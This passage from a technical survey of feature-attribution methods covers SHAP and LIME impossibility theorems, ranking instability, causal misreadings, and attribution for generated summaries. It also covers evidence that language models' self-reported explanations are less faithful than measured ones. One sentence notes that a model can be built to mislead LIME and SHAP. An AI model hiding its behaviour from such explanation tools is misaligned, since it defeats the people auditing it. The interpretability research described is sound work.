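| $40,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $60,000 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

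For an applicant who earns $40,000, completeness requires the score for income to be 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 in both models. If the applicant's income rose to $60,000, the chance of approval would rise to 0.70 at lender A and fall to 0.20 at lender B. Someone who knows only the score has to make the same prediction for both lenders, and will be wrong about one of them.

Linearity extends the argument to many features. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its function's value at the actual input and on that function's average. You can make the function rise or fall near the input without changing its value there, then adjust it further away to keep the average the same. The score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which way the function slopes near the input.

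The same ambiguity can arise with words. A second classifier could agree with the first on the empty text and on "not bad", but give 0.75 for "not" alone and 0.45 for "bad" alone. Its Shapley values would also be +0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". Yet deleting "bad" from the review would raise this classifier's probability of "positive" by 0.05 and lower the first classifier's by 0.30.

The theorem covers several uses of attributions, including predicting how the output responds to a small change in a feature, telling people what they could change to get a different decision (recourse), and finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, because LIME's scores don't have to add up to anything in particular, but this is no evidence that LIME does better.

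This worst-case result shows that models with misleading scores exist, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them. Few real lenders would use a model that penalized a higher income so heavily. But users of an opaque model can't tell from the scores whether they are misleading, and someone who wants to hide a model's behavior can build it to mislead both LIME and SHAP.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly to answer it. The applicant who wonders whether a higher income would help needs one more query, with the higher income filled in. A user who wants to know whether a label depends on one word can delete the word and run the model again. Broader questions take more queries. At one second each, 20,000 queries would take a language model about five and a half hours, but they would at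 least answer the user's question.

*Impossibility Theorems* leaves open whether better scores are possible. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive. It starts with very simple models that output 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, defines good explanations for them, and adds those explanations together to explain more complicated models.

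Other critics have found cases where exact SHAP scores rank features in a misleading order. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several, including some for models that output real numbers. An invented example shows the problem. A model has two yes-or-no inputs. If input 1 is "yes", the output is 1 regardless of input 2. If input 1 is "no", the output is 2 when input 2 is "yes" and −2 when it is "no". Suppose all four combinations are equally common and the user wants to explain the output when both inputs are "yes".

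Input 1 alone determines that output, yet SHAP gives it a score of 0 and gives input 2 a score of +0.5. This happens because SHAP also considers what happens when input 1 is unknown. Learning that input 2 is "yes" then raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1.5. Revealing input 1 first raises the expected output by 0.5, while revealing it second lowers it by 0.5, so its effects average to 0. In response to such results, *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) proposes a new definition of SHAP scores that avoids the known flaws while still using Shapley values.

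### Rankings that change with retraining

Many people use SHAP to rank features by their importance to a model as a whole, usually by averaging the size of each feature's scores over many predictions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches each feature's importance in the model at hand. A stable ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed. A complete ranking puts one feature ahead in every pair, a meaning unrelated to the completeness of SHAP scores.

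The proof is four lines long. When two features carry nearly the same information, some training runs produce a model that relies more on one, and others produce a model that relies more on the other. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for every model. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to the models that rely more on the lower-ranked feature.

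Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses both annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. A lender that has to tell rejected applicants the main reason could therefore give a different reason after retraining on the same data. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where two features can't be separated, which lowered the share of feature pairs whose order reversed to under 1%.

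They also write that their result "is not a criticism of SHAP", and this seems right. Each of the 20 rankings could be perfectly accurate about its own model. The instability matters to someone who wants to draw conclusions about the data, or about whatever model the lender trains next year. A rejected applicant wants to know about the model that made the decision, and for that purpose an average over 25 others could be less faithful. The remedy is also out of reach for large language models, which cost far too much to train 25 times. (Caraker and colleagues summarize the earlier impossibility theorem as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is a misreading, since SHAP has both.)

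### Scores mistaken for effects in the world

A SHAP score describes a model's output, but many researchers read it as a fact about whatever the model predicts. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% of them treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. Some used SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests.

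SHAP's own documentation warns against a version of this mistake. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article that Lundberg co-wrote, simulate a company that wants to predict which subscribers will renew. They trained a model on eight features with XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees. Because they had written the simulation themselves, they could compare the SHAP scores with the true effect of each feature:

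| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP scores | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more likely to renew | None from reporting; encountering bugs makes renewal less likely |
| Discount | Larger discount, less likely to renew | Slightly more likely to renew |
| Advertising spending | More spending, more likely to renew | None |
| State of the economy | Better economy, more likely to renew | More likely to renew |

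The model relied on real correlations. People who need the product use it more, so they find and report more bugs, but they renew anyway. Sales staff offer the largest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. The company did not measure how much each customer needed the product, so the model used bug reports and discounts as substitutes. These work for forecasting revenue, but a manager who took the scores as advice would wrongly conclude that adding bugs and ending discounts would increase renewals.

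The result for advertising is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. The simulated company spent more on advertising to active users and to those with a recent upgrade, and both groups were more likely to renew. XGBoost favors simple models, so it used advertising spending to summarize usage and upgrades. The company had data on both, so Dillon and colleagues could correct for them with a method designed for estimating causes. They then found no evidence that advertising had an effect. The economy's score was right without this correction because the economy varied independently of everything else in the simulation.

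In simulations with known relationships, Wang and colleagues found that SHAP and LIME often recovered the direction and relative strength of effects reasonably well on average, but were far off in some cases even when the model predicted well. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause of these errors. Explanations were more reliable when several equally accurate models gave similar ones, which researchers can check without knowing the true relationships. Wang and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME can suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

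### The defense of a narrower question

Defenders of SHAP accept much of this but say the scores correctly answer a narrower question than many users have in mind. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues had argued that using Shapley values for feature importance creates mathematical problems, and that solving them adds further complications, such as the need for causal reasoning. They also doubted that Shapley values suit what people want from an explanation. Chen and colleagues, who include both inventors of SHAP, answered that each way of handling missing features is meaningful if the user applies it to the right problem.

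Chen and colleagues tested this on two problems. The first used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their scores and then set them, one after another, to the average for all applicants. The predicted risk fell much faster with scores calculated by assuming the features were independent than with scores based on conditional averages, which give some credit to features the model doesn't use. They call the scores that assume independence "true to the model" and consider them the right choice for most explanations.

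In the other test, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The scores based on conditional averages found more of the 40 genes, because they spread the credit over groups of genes that vary together. Chen and colleagues call these scores "true to the data". The aim was to choose genes for further testing, which fits Wang and colleagues' advice to treat the scores as a source of hypotheses.

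The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because its model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds, the scale Chen and colleagues measured. In such a model, setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly the feature's SHAP value under independence, so those scores were bound to do well. The impossibility theorem rules out any such general guarantee for neural networks. The defense holds for users who want to know how a prediction differs from the average and accept Shapley's rule for dividing that difference among the features. It doesn't help those who want to know what would happen if an applicant earned more or a reviewer left out a word, unless they also make that change and rerun the model.

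Sarpong and Commey take a similar view of attribution in general. They hold that every method defines importance through its own assumptions, and they ask researchers to report those assumptions with the scores. For the two-word review, a user would need to know that the classifier's output was the probability of "positive", that "missing" words were deleted, and that the scores measure the difference from the classifier's 0.50 rating of an empty text.

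## Tracing a generated summary back to a long document

Someone reading a language model's summary of a news article may want to know which parts of the article led to it, or whether the article supports it at all. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced MExGen, which extends LIME and SHAP to tasks like summarization. MExGen removes parts of the article, runs the model on what is left, and scores each part by how much the output changes. In one example, the highest-scoring phrases included "further skeletal remains", which the summary closely paraphrased, and the name of the M54, which the summary called a motorway.

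MExGen has to overcome three obstacles. The model's output is text, but attribution methods need a number. A long article has many parts to score. Each query also takes a lot of compute, because a large model has to process the article again and often write a new summary.

### Turning a summary into a number

A scalarizer is a function that turns generated text into one number. If the software can read the model's token probabilities, MExGen uses the average log probability of the original summary:

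*S*(*x*) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the article or a shortened copy of it, and the sum runs over the ℓ tokens of the original summary, *y*₁ to *y*_ℓ. The software gives the model the shortened article followed by the original summary and reads off the probability of each summary token in turn, so the model doesn't write a new summary.

Suppose the tokens of a three-token summary have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 given the full article. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.34. If deleting one sentence from the article lowers the second probability to 0.05, the average falls to −1.11, and the sentence's leave-one-out score is the difference, 0.77. Dividing by the summary's length, ℓ, keeps long summaries from getting lower values just because they have more tokens. For a one-token output, the formula gives the log probability of a class, as in text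 classification.

If only text is available, the model has to write a new summary from each shortened article, and the scalarizer measures how similar the new summary is to the original summary. It can convert both summaries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compare those. BERTScore does this token by token. BARTScore uses a second, smaller language model to measure how probable the original summary is given the new one.

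An output can differ from the original and still be correct. The paper illustrates this step with the question "Where was Beyoncé born?" and a passage from which the model answers that she was born and raised in Houston. After the software deletes "and raised" from the passage, the model answers that she was born in Houston. That answers the question equally well, but the scalarizer in the illustration gives it 0.4, compared with 1.0 for the original. The phrase "and raised" therefore gets credit for affecting the wording of the answer, although the model didn't need it to answer the question.

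The choice of scalarizer affects which parts look important. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings for DistilBART, a small summarization model, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings based on log probability had a correlation of 0.58 with those based on BERTScore and 0.43 with those based on BARTScore. The researchers recommend log probability where it is available, because the parts it identified also mattered under the other scalarizers. Among the text-only options, BERTScore came closest to log probability.

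### Fewer parts and fewer queries

MExGen divides the article into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words. It finds phrases with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and limits them to about ten words. Users can mark instructions and punctuation to be kept in every copy. MExGen deletes the parts it tests. The researchers also tried having another language model replace them with different words, as *LIME-LLM* recommends, but saw no measurable benefit.

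It can score the parts in three ways:

- **Leave-one-out** deletes each part once and records how far the scalarizer falls.
- **C-LIME** fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but takes only 5 or 10 samples per part and removes at most two or three parts at once.
- **L-SHAP** estimates Shapley values but removes a part only in combination with its neighbors. With one neighbor on each side, a part's score is a weighted average of four drops: the drop when both neighbors are present (weight 1/3), when either one is missing (1/6 each), and when both are missing (1/3). These are the weights for an exact Shapley value with three words.

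LIME chooses at random how many parts to remove. On average, a copy of a 40-sentence article therefore lacks about 20 sentences, and the model's summary of that copy reveals little about its summary of the full article. C-LIME removes at most three sentences, following the finding by Tan and colleagues that LIME does better with samples close to the original input. It also replaces LIME's kernel with one that gives copies missing one sentence the same total weight as copies missing two, however many of each there are.

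For an article of 40 sentences, the methods need the following numbers of queries, in addition to one for the full article:

| Method | Queries | Time at one second per query |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 40 | 40 seconds |
| L-SHAP, one neighbor on each side, reusing repeated copies | 155 | 2 minutes 35 seconds |
| C-LIME, 5 samples per sentence | 200 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| C-LIME, 10 samples per sentence | 400 | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
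| LIME, default for text | 5,000 | 83 minutes |
| Exact Shapley values | about 1.1 trillion | about 35,000 years |

Finer explanations need more queries. If each of the 40 sentences has 20 words in five phrases, C-LIME with 5 samples per part takes 1,000 queries to score every phrase and 4,000 to score every word. MExGen avoids most of these queries by scoring whole sentences first, splitting only the highest-scoring ones into phrases, and then scoring the mixture of phrases and sentences. Leave-one-out on the 40 sentences takes 40 queries. Splitting the top quarter gives 50 phrases alongside 30 whole sentences, and scoring these 80 parts at 5 samples each takes another 400, for a total of 440.

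These savings depend on the article having little repetition. News stories often state the main fact in the opening paragraph and repeat it later. Deleting just one of these sentences may then leave the summary unchanged, so both get low scores and MExGen never splits them into phrases. L-SHAP can't detect the duplication unless the sentences are close together. C-LIME can remove any two sentences at once, but 40 sentences form 780 pairs, and 200 samples miss most of them.

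### Tests on news articles and questions

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on two collections of news articles, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They used DistilBART, the larger Flan-UL2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for summarization, and Llama-3 and the smaller Flan-T5-Large for question answering. They used 500 or 1,000 examples for each pair of model and dataset.

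Their test resembles comprehensiveness. It deletes parts of the article in order of score per token, highest first, until at least 20% of the tokens are gone, and plots how far the scalarizer's value falls along the way. The area under the curve is large if the explanation ranked the most influential parts first. The main competitor was PartitionSHAP, from the SHAP software library, which groups neighboring tokens and gives every token in a group the same score. It had at least as many queries as MExGen. Within each row below, all the methods used the same scalarizer as the test. Scalarizers differ between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

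| Dataset | Model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
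| SQuAD | Llama-3 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |

MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. The exception was Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, where MExGen was ahead for the first 5% of tokens and then fell behind. The researchers suggest that PartitionSHAP did better later because it removes larger groups of tokens, which can reveal larger changes. This fits the concern about repetition, since only removing many parts together can show that several sentences support the same summary.

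Leave-one-out, which takes the least compute, did almost as well as the other two methods. One reason is that for Flan-UL2 and Llama-3, all three versions of MExGen used leave-one-out to choose which sentences to split. Another is that deletion tests favor methods based on deletion. Someone who only needs a ranking of sentences loses little by choosing leave-one-out.

CaptumLIME, a version of LIME for generated text, requires token probabilities, and the researchers could run it only with DistilBART on XSUM. C-LIME clearly did better than CaptumLIME with the same text segments and the same number of queries, so the improvement must come from how C-LIME chooses and weights its samples.

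The researchers also surveyed 88 self-described machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each saw XSUM articles with DistilBART's summaries and compared pairs of explanations, shown as colored highlights. When asked which explanation better captured how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose the one based on BERTScore and 35% the one based on log probability. Participants rated C-LIME above L-SHAP. They did not rate it significantly above PartitionSHAP, although C-LIME had scored 13.6 to PartitionSHAP's 9.4 for this model and dataset.

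The survey measured plausibility, since participants could see the article and the summary but not how the model produced the summary. They may have preferred BERTScore's explanations because BERTScore compares the text of summaries, much as a reader would. Log probability comes directly from the model, and the participants' preference is not evidence that BERTScore reflects the model better.

### Asking the model for its own ranking

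All these methods take dozens or hundreds of queries, but the model can rank the parts of the article in a single reply. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, and Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller one. They gave each model its summary and the article, divided into the same parts that MExGen used, each preceded by a numbered tag. They then asked it to list the numbers of the parts that had been most important for producing the summary, in order. The list had to include 30% of the parts, slightly more than the deletion test would use.

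| Dataset | Model | Scalarizer | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | Log probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3 | Log probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3 | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
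| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

C-LIME did better than the models' own rankings every time. The margin was large for Granite with log probability and very small for DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail, where the model's own ranking tied with leave-one-out.

The test's design may explain part of the margin. MExGen optimized its ranking for the same scalarizer that the test used, while the models had no information about which scalarizer that would be. The test also counts deleted tokens, so deleting a short phrase scores better than deleting an equally influential long sentence. MExGen's ranking takes length into account, but the prompt asked the models only about importance. Scoring the rankings with a different scalarizer would have shown how much the first advantage mattered. The comparison also has no random ranking, so it is hard to tell whether Granite's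 7.1 reflects any knowledge of what influenced its summary.

Measurement still did better than self-explanation for these two models, particularly the smaller one. MExGen also gives each part a numerical score, which the researchers expect would be harder for a model to produce than a ranking. But DeepSeek-V3 is far behind the best models of late 2026, and given the small gap on CNN/Daily Mail, the same margin may not hold for them.

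### When the same input gives different outputs

In these experiments, the models used greedy generation, so the same article always led to the same summary. Many products instead sample tokens according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this affects Shapley values. SHAP's scores normally add up to the total change in output because the value of each intermediate subset is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. If the software runs the model afresh each time, the two values can differ, and the scores may no longer add up to the total change.

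Suppose a prompt has two parts, A and B, and the scalarizer gives 0 for an empty prompt, 0.3 for B alone and 1 for both (invented numbers). The software needs the value for A alone twice. It gets 0.6 when it calculates A's score and 0.4 when it calculates B's:

A: ½ · (0.6 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0.3) = 0.65

B: ½ · (0.3 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0.4) = 0.45

The scores add up to 1.10 instead of 1. If the software caches the first value, storing 0.6 and reusing it, B's score becomes 0.35 and the total is exactly 1. Caching also saves queries, because with ten parts the calculation uses 10,240 values but covers only 1,024 different subsets.

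Caching guarantees that the scores add up, but it doesn't make them more certain. If the first run had produced 0.4, the software would have cached that instead and given A 0.55 and B 0.45, which also add up to 1. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model seem less random to users than it is. Averaging several outputs for each subset reduces the noise, and caching that average also makes the scores add up, but every extra output requires more queries.

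Leave-one-out scores may not add up to the total effect, even when the model isn't random. Naudot and colleagues show this with a two-part input whose value is 1 when both parts are present and 0 otherwise. A question that the model can answer only by combining two facts would behave this way. Deleting either part lowers the value from 1 to 0, so each part scores 1 and the scores total 2, although the two parts together raised the value by only 1. Shapley values give each part ½. Leave-one-out counts the same effect twice when parts depend on each other in this way, but it missed the effect of the two interchangeable adjectives in "a dull and boring movie". Its scores can still rank sentences, but they don't measure each sentence's share of the credit for a summary.

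Naudot and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini guessed a disease from a list of symptoms. Each symptom was one part of the input, and the scalarizer compared the embedding of each answer with that of the original answer. They used Shapley values computed without caching as the reference. The cached values matched the reference most consistently as the number of symptoms changed, while leave-one-out fluctuated. A version that varied only three adjacent symptoms at a time, which needs about 64 queries for ten symptoms, fell in between. Some of the disagreement was noise, because the reference values were also random.

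In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) measure the randomness in a model's outputs instead of suppressing it. They replace a token with one of similar meaning and generate many outputs from both the original and the changed prompt. They then compare how much the original outputs differ from one another with how much they differ from the new ones. If the two amounts are about the same, the replacement had no detectable effect. In one illustration, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the name of the person asking, which should have been irrelevant. The method needs many queries, for example 820 to generate 20 outputs per prompt with one replacement for each of 40 parts of the prompt.

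### Explaining a cheaper stand-in

Some newer methods query the original model less often by explaining a smaller model instead. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model once to get its answer, then gives shortened prompts to a smaller open model and measures how the probability of that answer changes. The open model provides log probabilities even when the closed model's provider doesn't reveal them, and keeping the answer fixed avoids the noise of generating new text.

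Picov and Goru compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, a LIME-like method that has the closed model write a new answer for every perturbation. They marked the five most influential words in each of 50 exam questions by hand and checked how well each method found them. Both methods used 60 perturbations. RoPE-LIME, with an open model called Qwen-8B, reached an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for gSMILE with GPT-4o-mini. (F1 combines the share of marked words that a method finds with the share of its choices that are correct, and its maximum is 1.)

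In a second test, the parts were sentences from documents that accompanied a question, and annotators had marked the ones that supported the answer. RoPE-LIME used a sampling scheme whose computation grows slowly with the number of sentences, and it beat leave-one-out for documents of every length. With 9 to 11 sentences, RoPE-LIME had an F1 score of 0.46, compared with 0.27 for leave-one-out. Picov and Goru chose the best sampling settings for each length on the same data, which makes the margin look somewhat larger than it would on new documents.

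Neither test shows that the explanations are faithful to the closed model. People marked the words and sentences that ought to matter, so the scores measure agreement with human judgment. Qwen-8B may assign an answer a high probability because of one sentence when GPT-4o-mini wrote it because of another, and the procedure would not reveal the difference. To check, one could delete the top-ranked sentences and query the closed model a few more times.

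*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a stand-in for each language model. A small network trained on prompts and the model's responses learns to give low "energy", a measure of mismatch, to pairs that belong together and high energy to mismatched pairs. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the response. Collecting the training data takes 20,000 queries, but explanations afterwards require none.

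Rezaee and colleagues compare their stand-in with a version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so the stand-in uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. Their prompts averaged about 15 sentences, for which C-LIME with 5 samples per sentence would need only 75 queries. Compared with C-LIME, the stand-in would take 267 prompts to save queries. It could still suit a company that audits thousands of similar outputs, but not someone with a question about one summary.

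They tested the explanations on short biographies that two language models had written from lists of facts. For a chosen sentence of the biography, they measured how well the model preserved it when given only the facts the explanation had selected, and subtracted how well the model preserved it when given only the remaining facts. A larger difference indicates a better explanation. One measure used an entailment model, which judges whether the new biography implies the original sentence. Another used the probability of the original sentence.

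| Source of the explanation | Llama-3.1-8B, entailment | Gemma-2-9B, entailment | Llama-3.1-8B, probability | Gemma-2-9B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained stand-in | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| The model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.147 | 0.014 |
| Matching the wording | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

LIME beat the stand-in in every column. Gemma's explanation of its own output was the best in the table for Gemma under entailment and the worst under probability. The simple method of looking for facts whose wording reappeared in the biography came last for Llama under entailment but far ahead of everything else under probability. Because the results depend so much on the measure, the table supports the stand-in as a low-compute approximation but doesn't establish a general ranking of the four methods.

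A score for a whole summary doesn't show where one date or name in it came from. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes a single output token to tokens in the source text. Its stand-in for the language model finds places in the source where similar words came before, then predicts the token by taking a vote among the tokens that followed. The stand-in is simple enough that software can calculate its Shapley values exactly without trying every subset. Those values are exact only for the stand-in, and the language model may have produced the token in another way.

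### Higher scores from keeping more of the input

Another weakness of the biography test is that an explanation selecting every fact would do extremely well, because the model would receive the full list in one run and nothing in the other. Rezaee and colleagues kept all sentences with positive scores instead of a fixed number of sentences, so a method could do better by selecting more.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in two existing measures, which are "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Instead of keeping the top-ranked words, the soft versions treat each word's score as the probability of keeping it. A word with a score of 0.9 stays in the input nine times out of ten. The sufficiency measure compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the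 random deletions:

soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

Δ is the distance between the original probabilities and those for the partly deleted input, and Δ₀ is the distance when every word is blank. The result is 1 if the kept words fully preserve the model's prediction, so higher is better (unlike with ordinary sufficiency). But a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, which usually preserves the prediction better whether or not the scores are good.

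On film reviews with a Llama model, four gradient-based methods kept about 20 words per review on average and scored between 0.086 and 0.089 for faithfulness. Random scores kept about 80 words and reached 0.132, so by this measure they were more faithful explanations than those of the four established methods.

Huang and Chan correct this by making every method keep the same expected share of the words. They raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals the target share. For example, a method that scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 keeps three of them on average. With α at about 5.8, the scores become roughly 0.54, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.05, and the method keeps one word on average. The ranking of the words stays the same. They repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and average the results.

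After this correction, random scores ranked last on average sufficiency for both models in the main experiment, a Llama model and a Mistral model. No method was consistently best. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models, but they had tuned it for each dataset using the same measures. Random scores still beat some established methods on comprehensiveness.

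MExGen's test avoids the original problem by deleting the same share of tokens for every method, but this doesn't make the inputs natural. In Huang and Chan's sufficiency test, most methods did better than random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods had ranked the top words wrongly or the model needed the surrounding text to interpret those words.

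## ChatGPT scoring the words in film reviews

In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran the first direct comparison between a language model's self-explanations and LIME. They had ChatGPT label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and rate how much each word had mattered, then compared its ratings with those from leave-one-out and LIME. ChatGPT has gone through several generations since then, so the numbers are out of date. But later researchers built on the experiment, and its main result, that the methods tied, is easy to misread.

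The researchers asked ChatGPT to score the importance of every word and punctuation mark from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), to three decimal places, and to give a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. They had it write its answer as a list in the programming language Python because they had trouble getting a consistent format any other way. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", ChatGPT rated "entertainment" and "education" at 0.75, "Offers" and "rare" at 0.5, and every other word at zero. It labeled the sentence positive with a confidence of 1.

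One prompt asked for the ratings before the label, and another asked for the label first. People don't naturally rate words to three decimal places, so the researchers also wrote two prompts that asked only for the most important words, about one in five of the total.

The researchers had no access to ChatGPT's token probabilities, so they used the confidence ChatGPT stated in its answers to compute both the leave-one-out and LIME explanations and the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores.

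### Asking for an explanation changes the model

Because a request for an explanation is part of the input, Huang and colleagues treat ChatGPT with instructions to explain itself as a different model from ChatGPT without them. Its accuracy did vary with the instructions:

| What the prompt asked for | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 92% |
| Label, then a rating for every word | 88% |
| A rating for every word, then the label | 85% |
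| Label, then the most important words | 83% |
| The most important words, then the label | 80% |

Each percentage point represents one sentence, so the gap between 88% and 85% could easily be chance. The drop from 92% to 80% is harder to attribute to chance, and ChatGPT was less accurate with all four prompts that requested an explanation than with the one that didn't. Huang and colleagues suggest that scores for single words are a poor basis for judging sentiment, so a label that depends on them is less accurate. That can't explain the losses when the label came first, because ChatGPT hadn't yet written any scores. Those losses must come from the request itself or some other difference in the prompts' wording. Users can avoid changing the answer by asking for the explanation in a later message.

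A fair comparison also has to use the same prompt throughout. To explain the answer-first classifier, leave-one-out and LIME had to query ChatGPT with the answer-first instructions, so ChatGPT wrote out ratings for every shortened sentence, which the researchers discarded. This made LIME very slow. The researchers cut the number of perturbations from the default of 5,000 to ten per token, an average of 183, and one explanation still took about 20 minutes. At that rate, 5,000 queries would have taken about nine hours. ChatGPT's own ratings needed no extra queries.

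### A tie between methods that disagreed

Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, Huang and colleagues measured how often removing the top-ranked word flipped the label, and what share of the words they had to remove, in order of importance, before it flipped.

| Order | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Label flips without the top word (higher is better) | Words removed before a flip (lower is better) |
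|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 64% |
| Answer first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 56% |
| Answer first | ChatGPT's ratings | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 56% |
| Explain first | Leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 57% |
| Explain first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | 50% |
| Explain first | ChatGPT's ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | 55% |

When ChatGPT answered before rating the words, its ratings had the same comprehensiveness as LIME and nearly the same sufficiency. No method did best on every measure. Leave-one-out was best at finding a single word that flips the label, which is what it tests for. The simple lists of important words did slightly better than LIME on sufficiency and worse on comprehensiveness.

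Yet the methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues point out that with older classifiers, methods that disagreed usually had quite different faithfulness scores as well. They suggest that the scores didn't differ much here because the tests may be too weak to tell good explanations from bad ones, or because all three methods may be mediocre and have missed a much better explanation.

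Redundant words could also produce this pattern. If one explanation of "a dull and boring movie" names "dull" and another names "boring", they disagree completely, but a classifier that needs only one of the adjectives will give both the same score. Disagreement between two explanations therefore does not prove that either is wrong.

### Rounded ratings and a rounded confidence

Sentences averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used an average of only 2.72 distinct ratings per sentence when it explained first and 5.69 when it answered first. Most ratings were round numbers such as 0.5. Many words had the same rating, and the researchers removed tied words in random order, so part of the ranking they tested was random.

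Huang and colleagues tried to get finer ratings by putting examples in the prompt, but ChatGPT copied ratings from the examples. If "the" had a rating of 0.163 in an example, it was likely to get 0.163 in the new sentence too. They conclude that the model was learning to imitate explanations people had provided, and they call this a fundamental flaw because an explanation should reflect the model's own reasoning.

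The confidence figure was just as coarse. For "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", ChatGPT gave 0.90. The researchers removed one word or punctuation mark after another:

| What was left | ChatGPT's figure |
|---|---|
| The full sentence | 0.90 |
| The sentence without "ever" | 0.90 |
| The sentence without "greatest" as well | 0.80 |
| "One of the, movies." | 0.80 |
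| "of the, movies." | 0.50 |
| A single comma | 0.50 |

In this sequence, removing "One" had three times the effect of removing "greatest". ChatGPT may have predicted the missing superlative, since "one of the" often introduces praise. Such predictions make a deletion test misleading, because the deleted word still influences the output.

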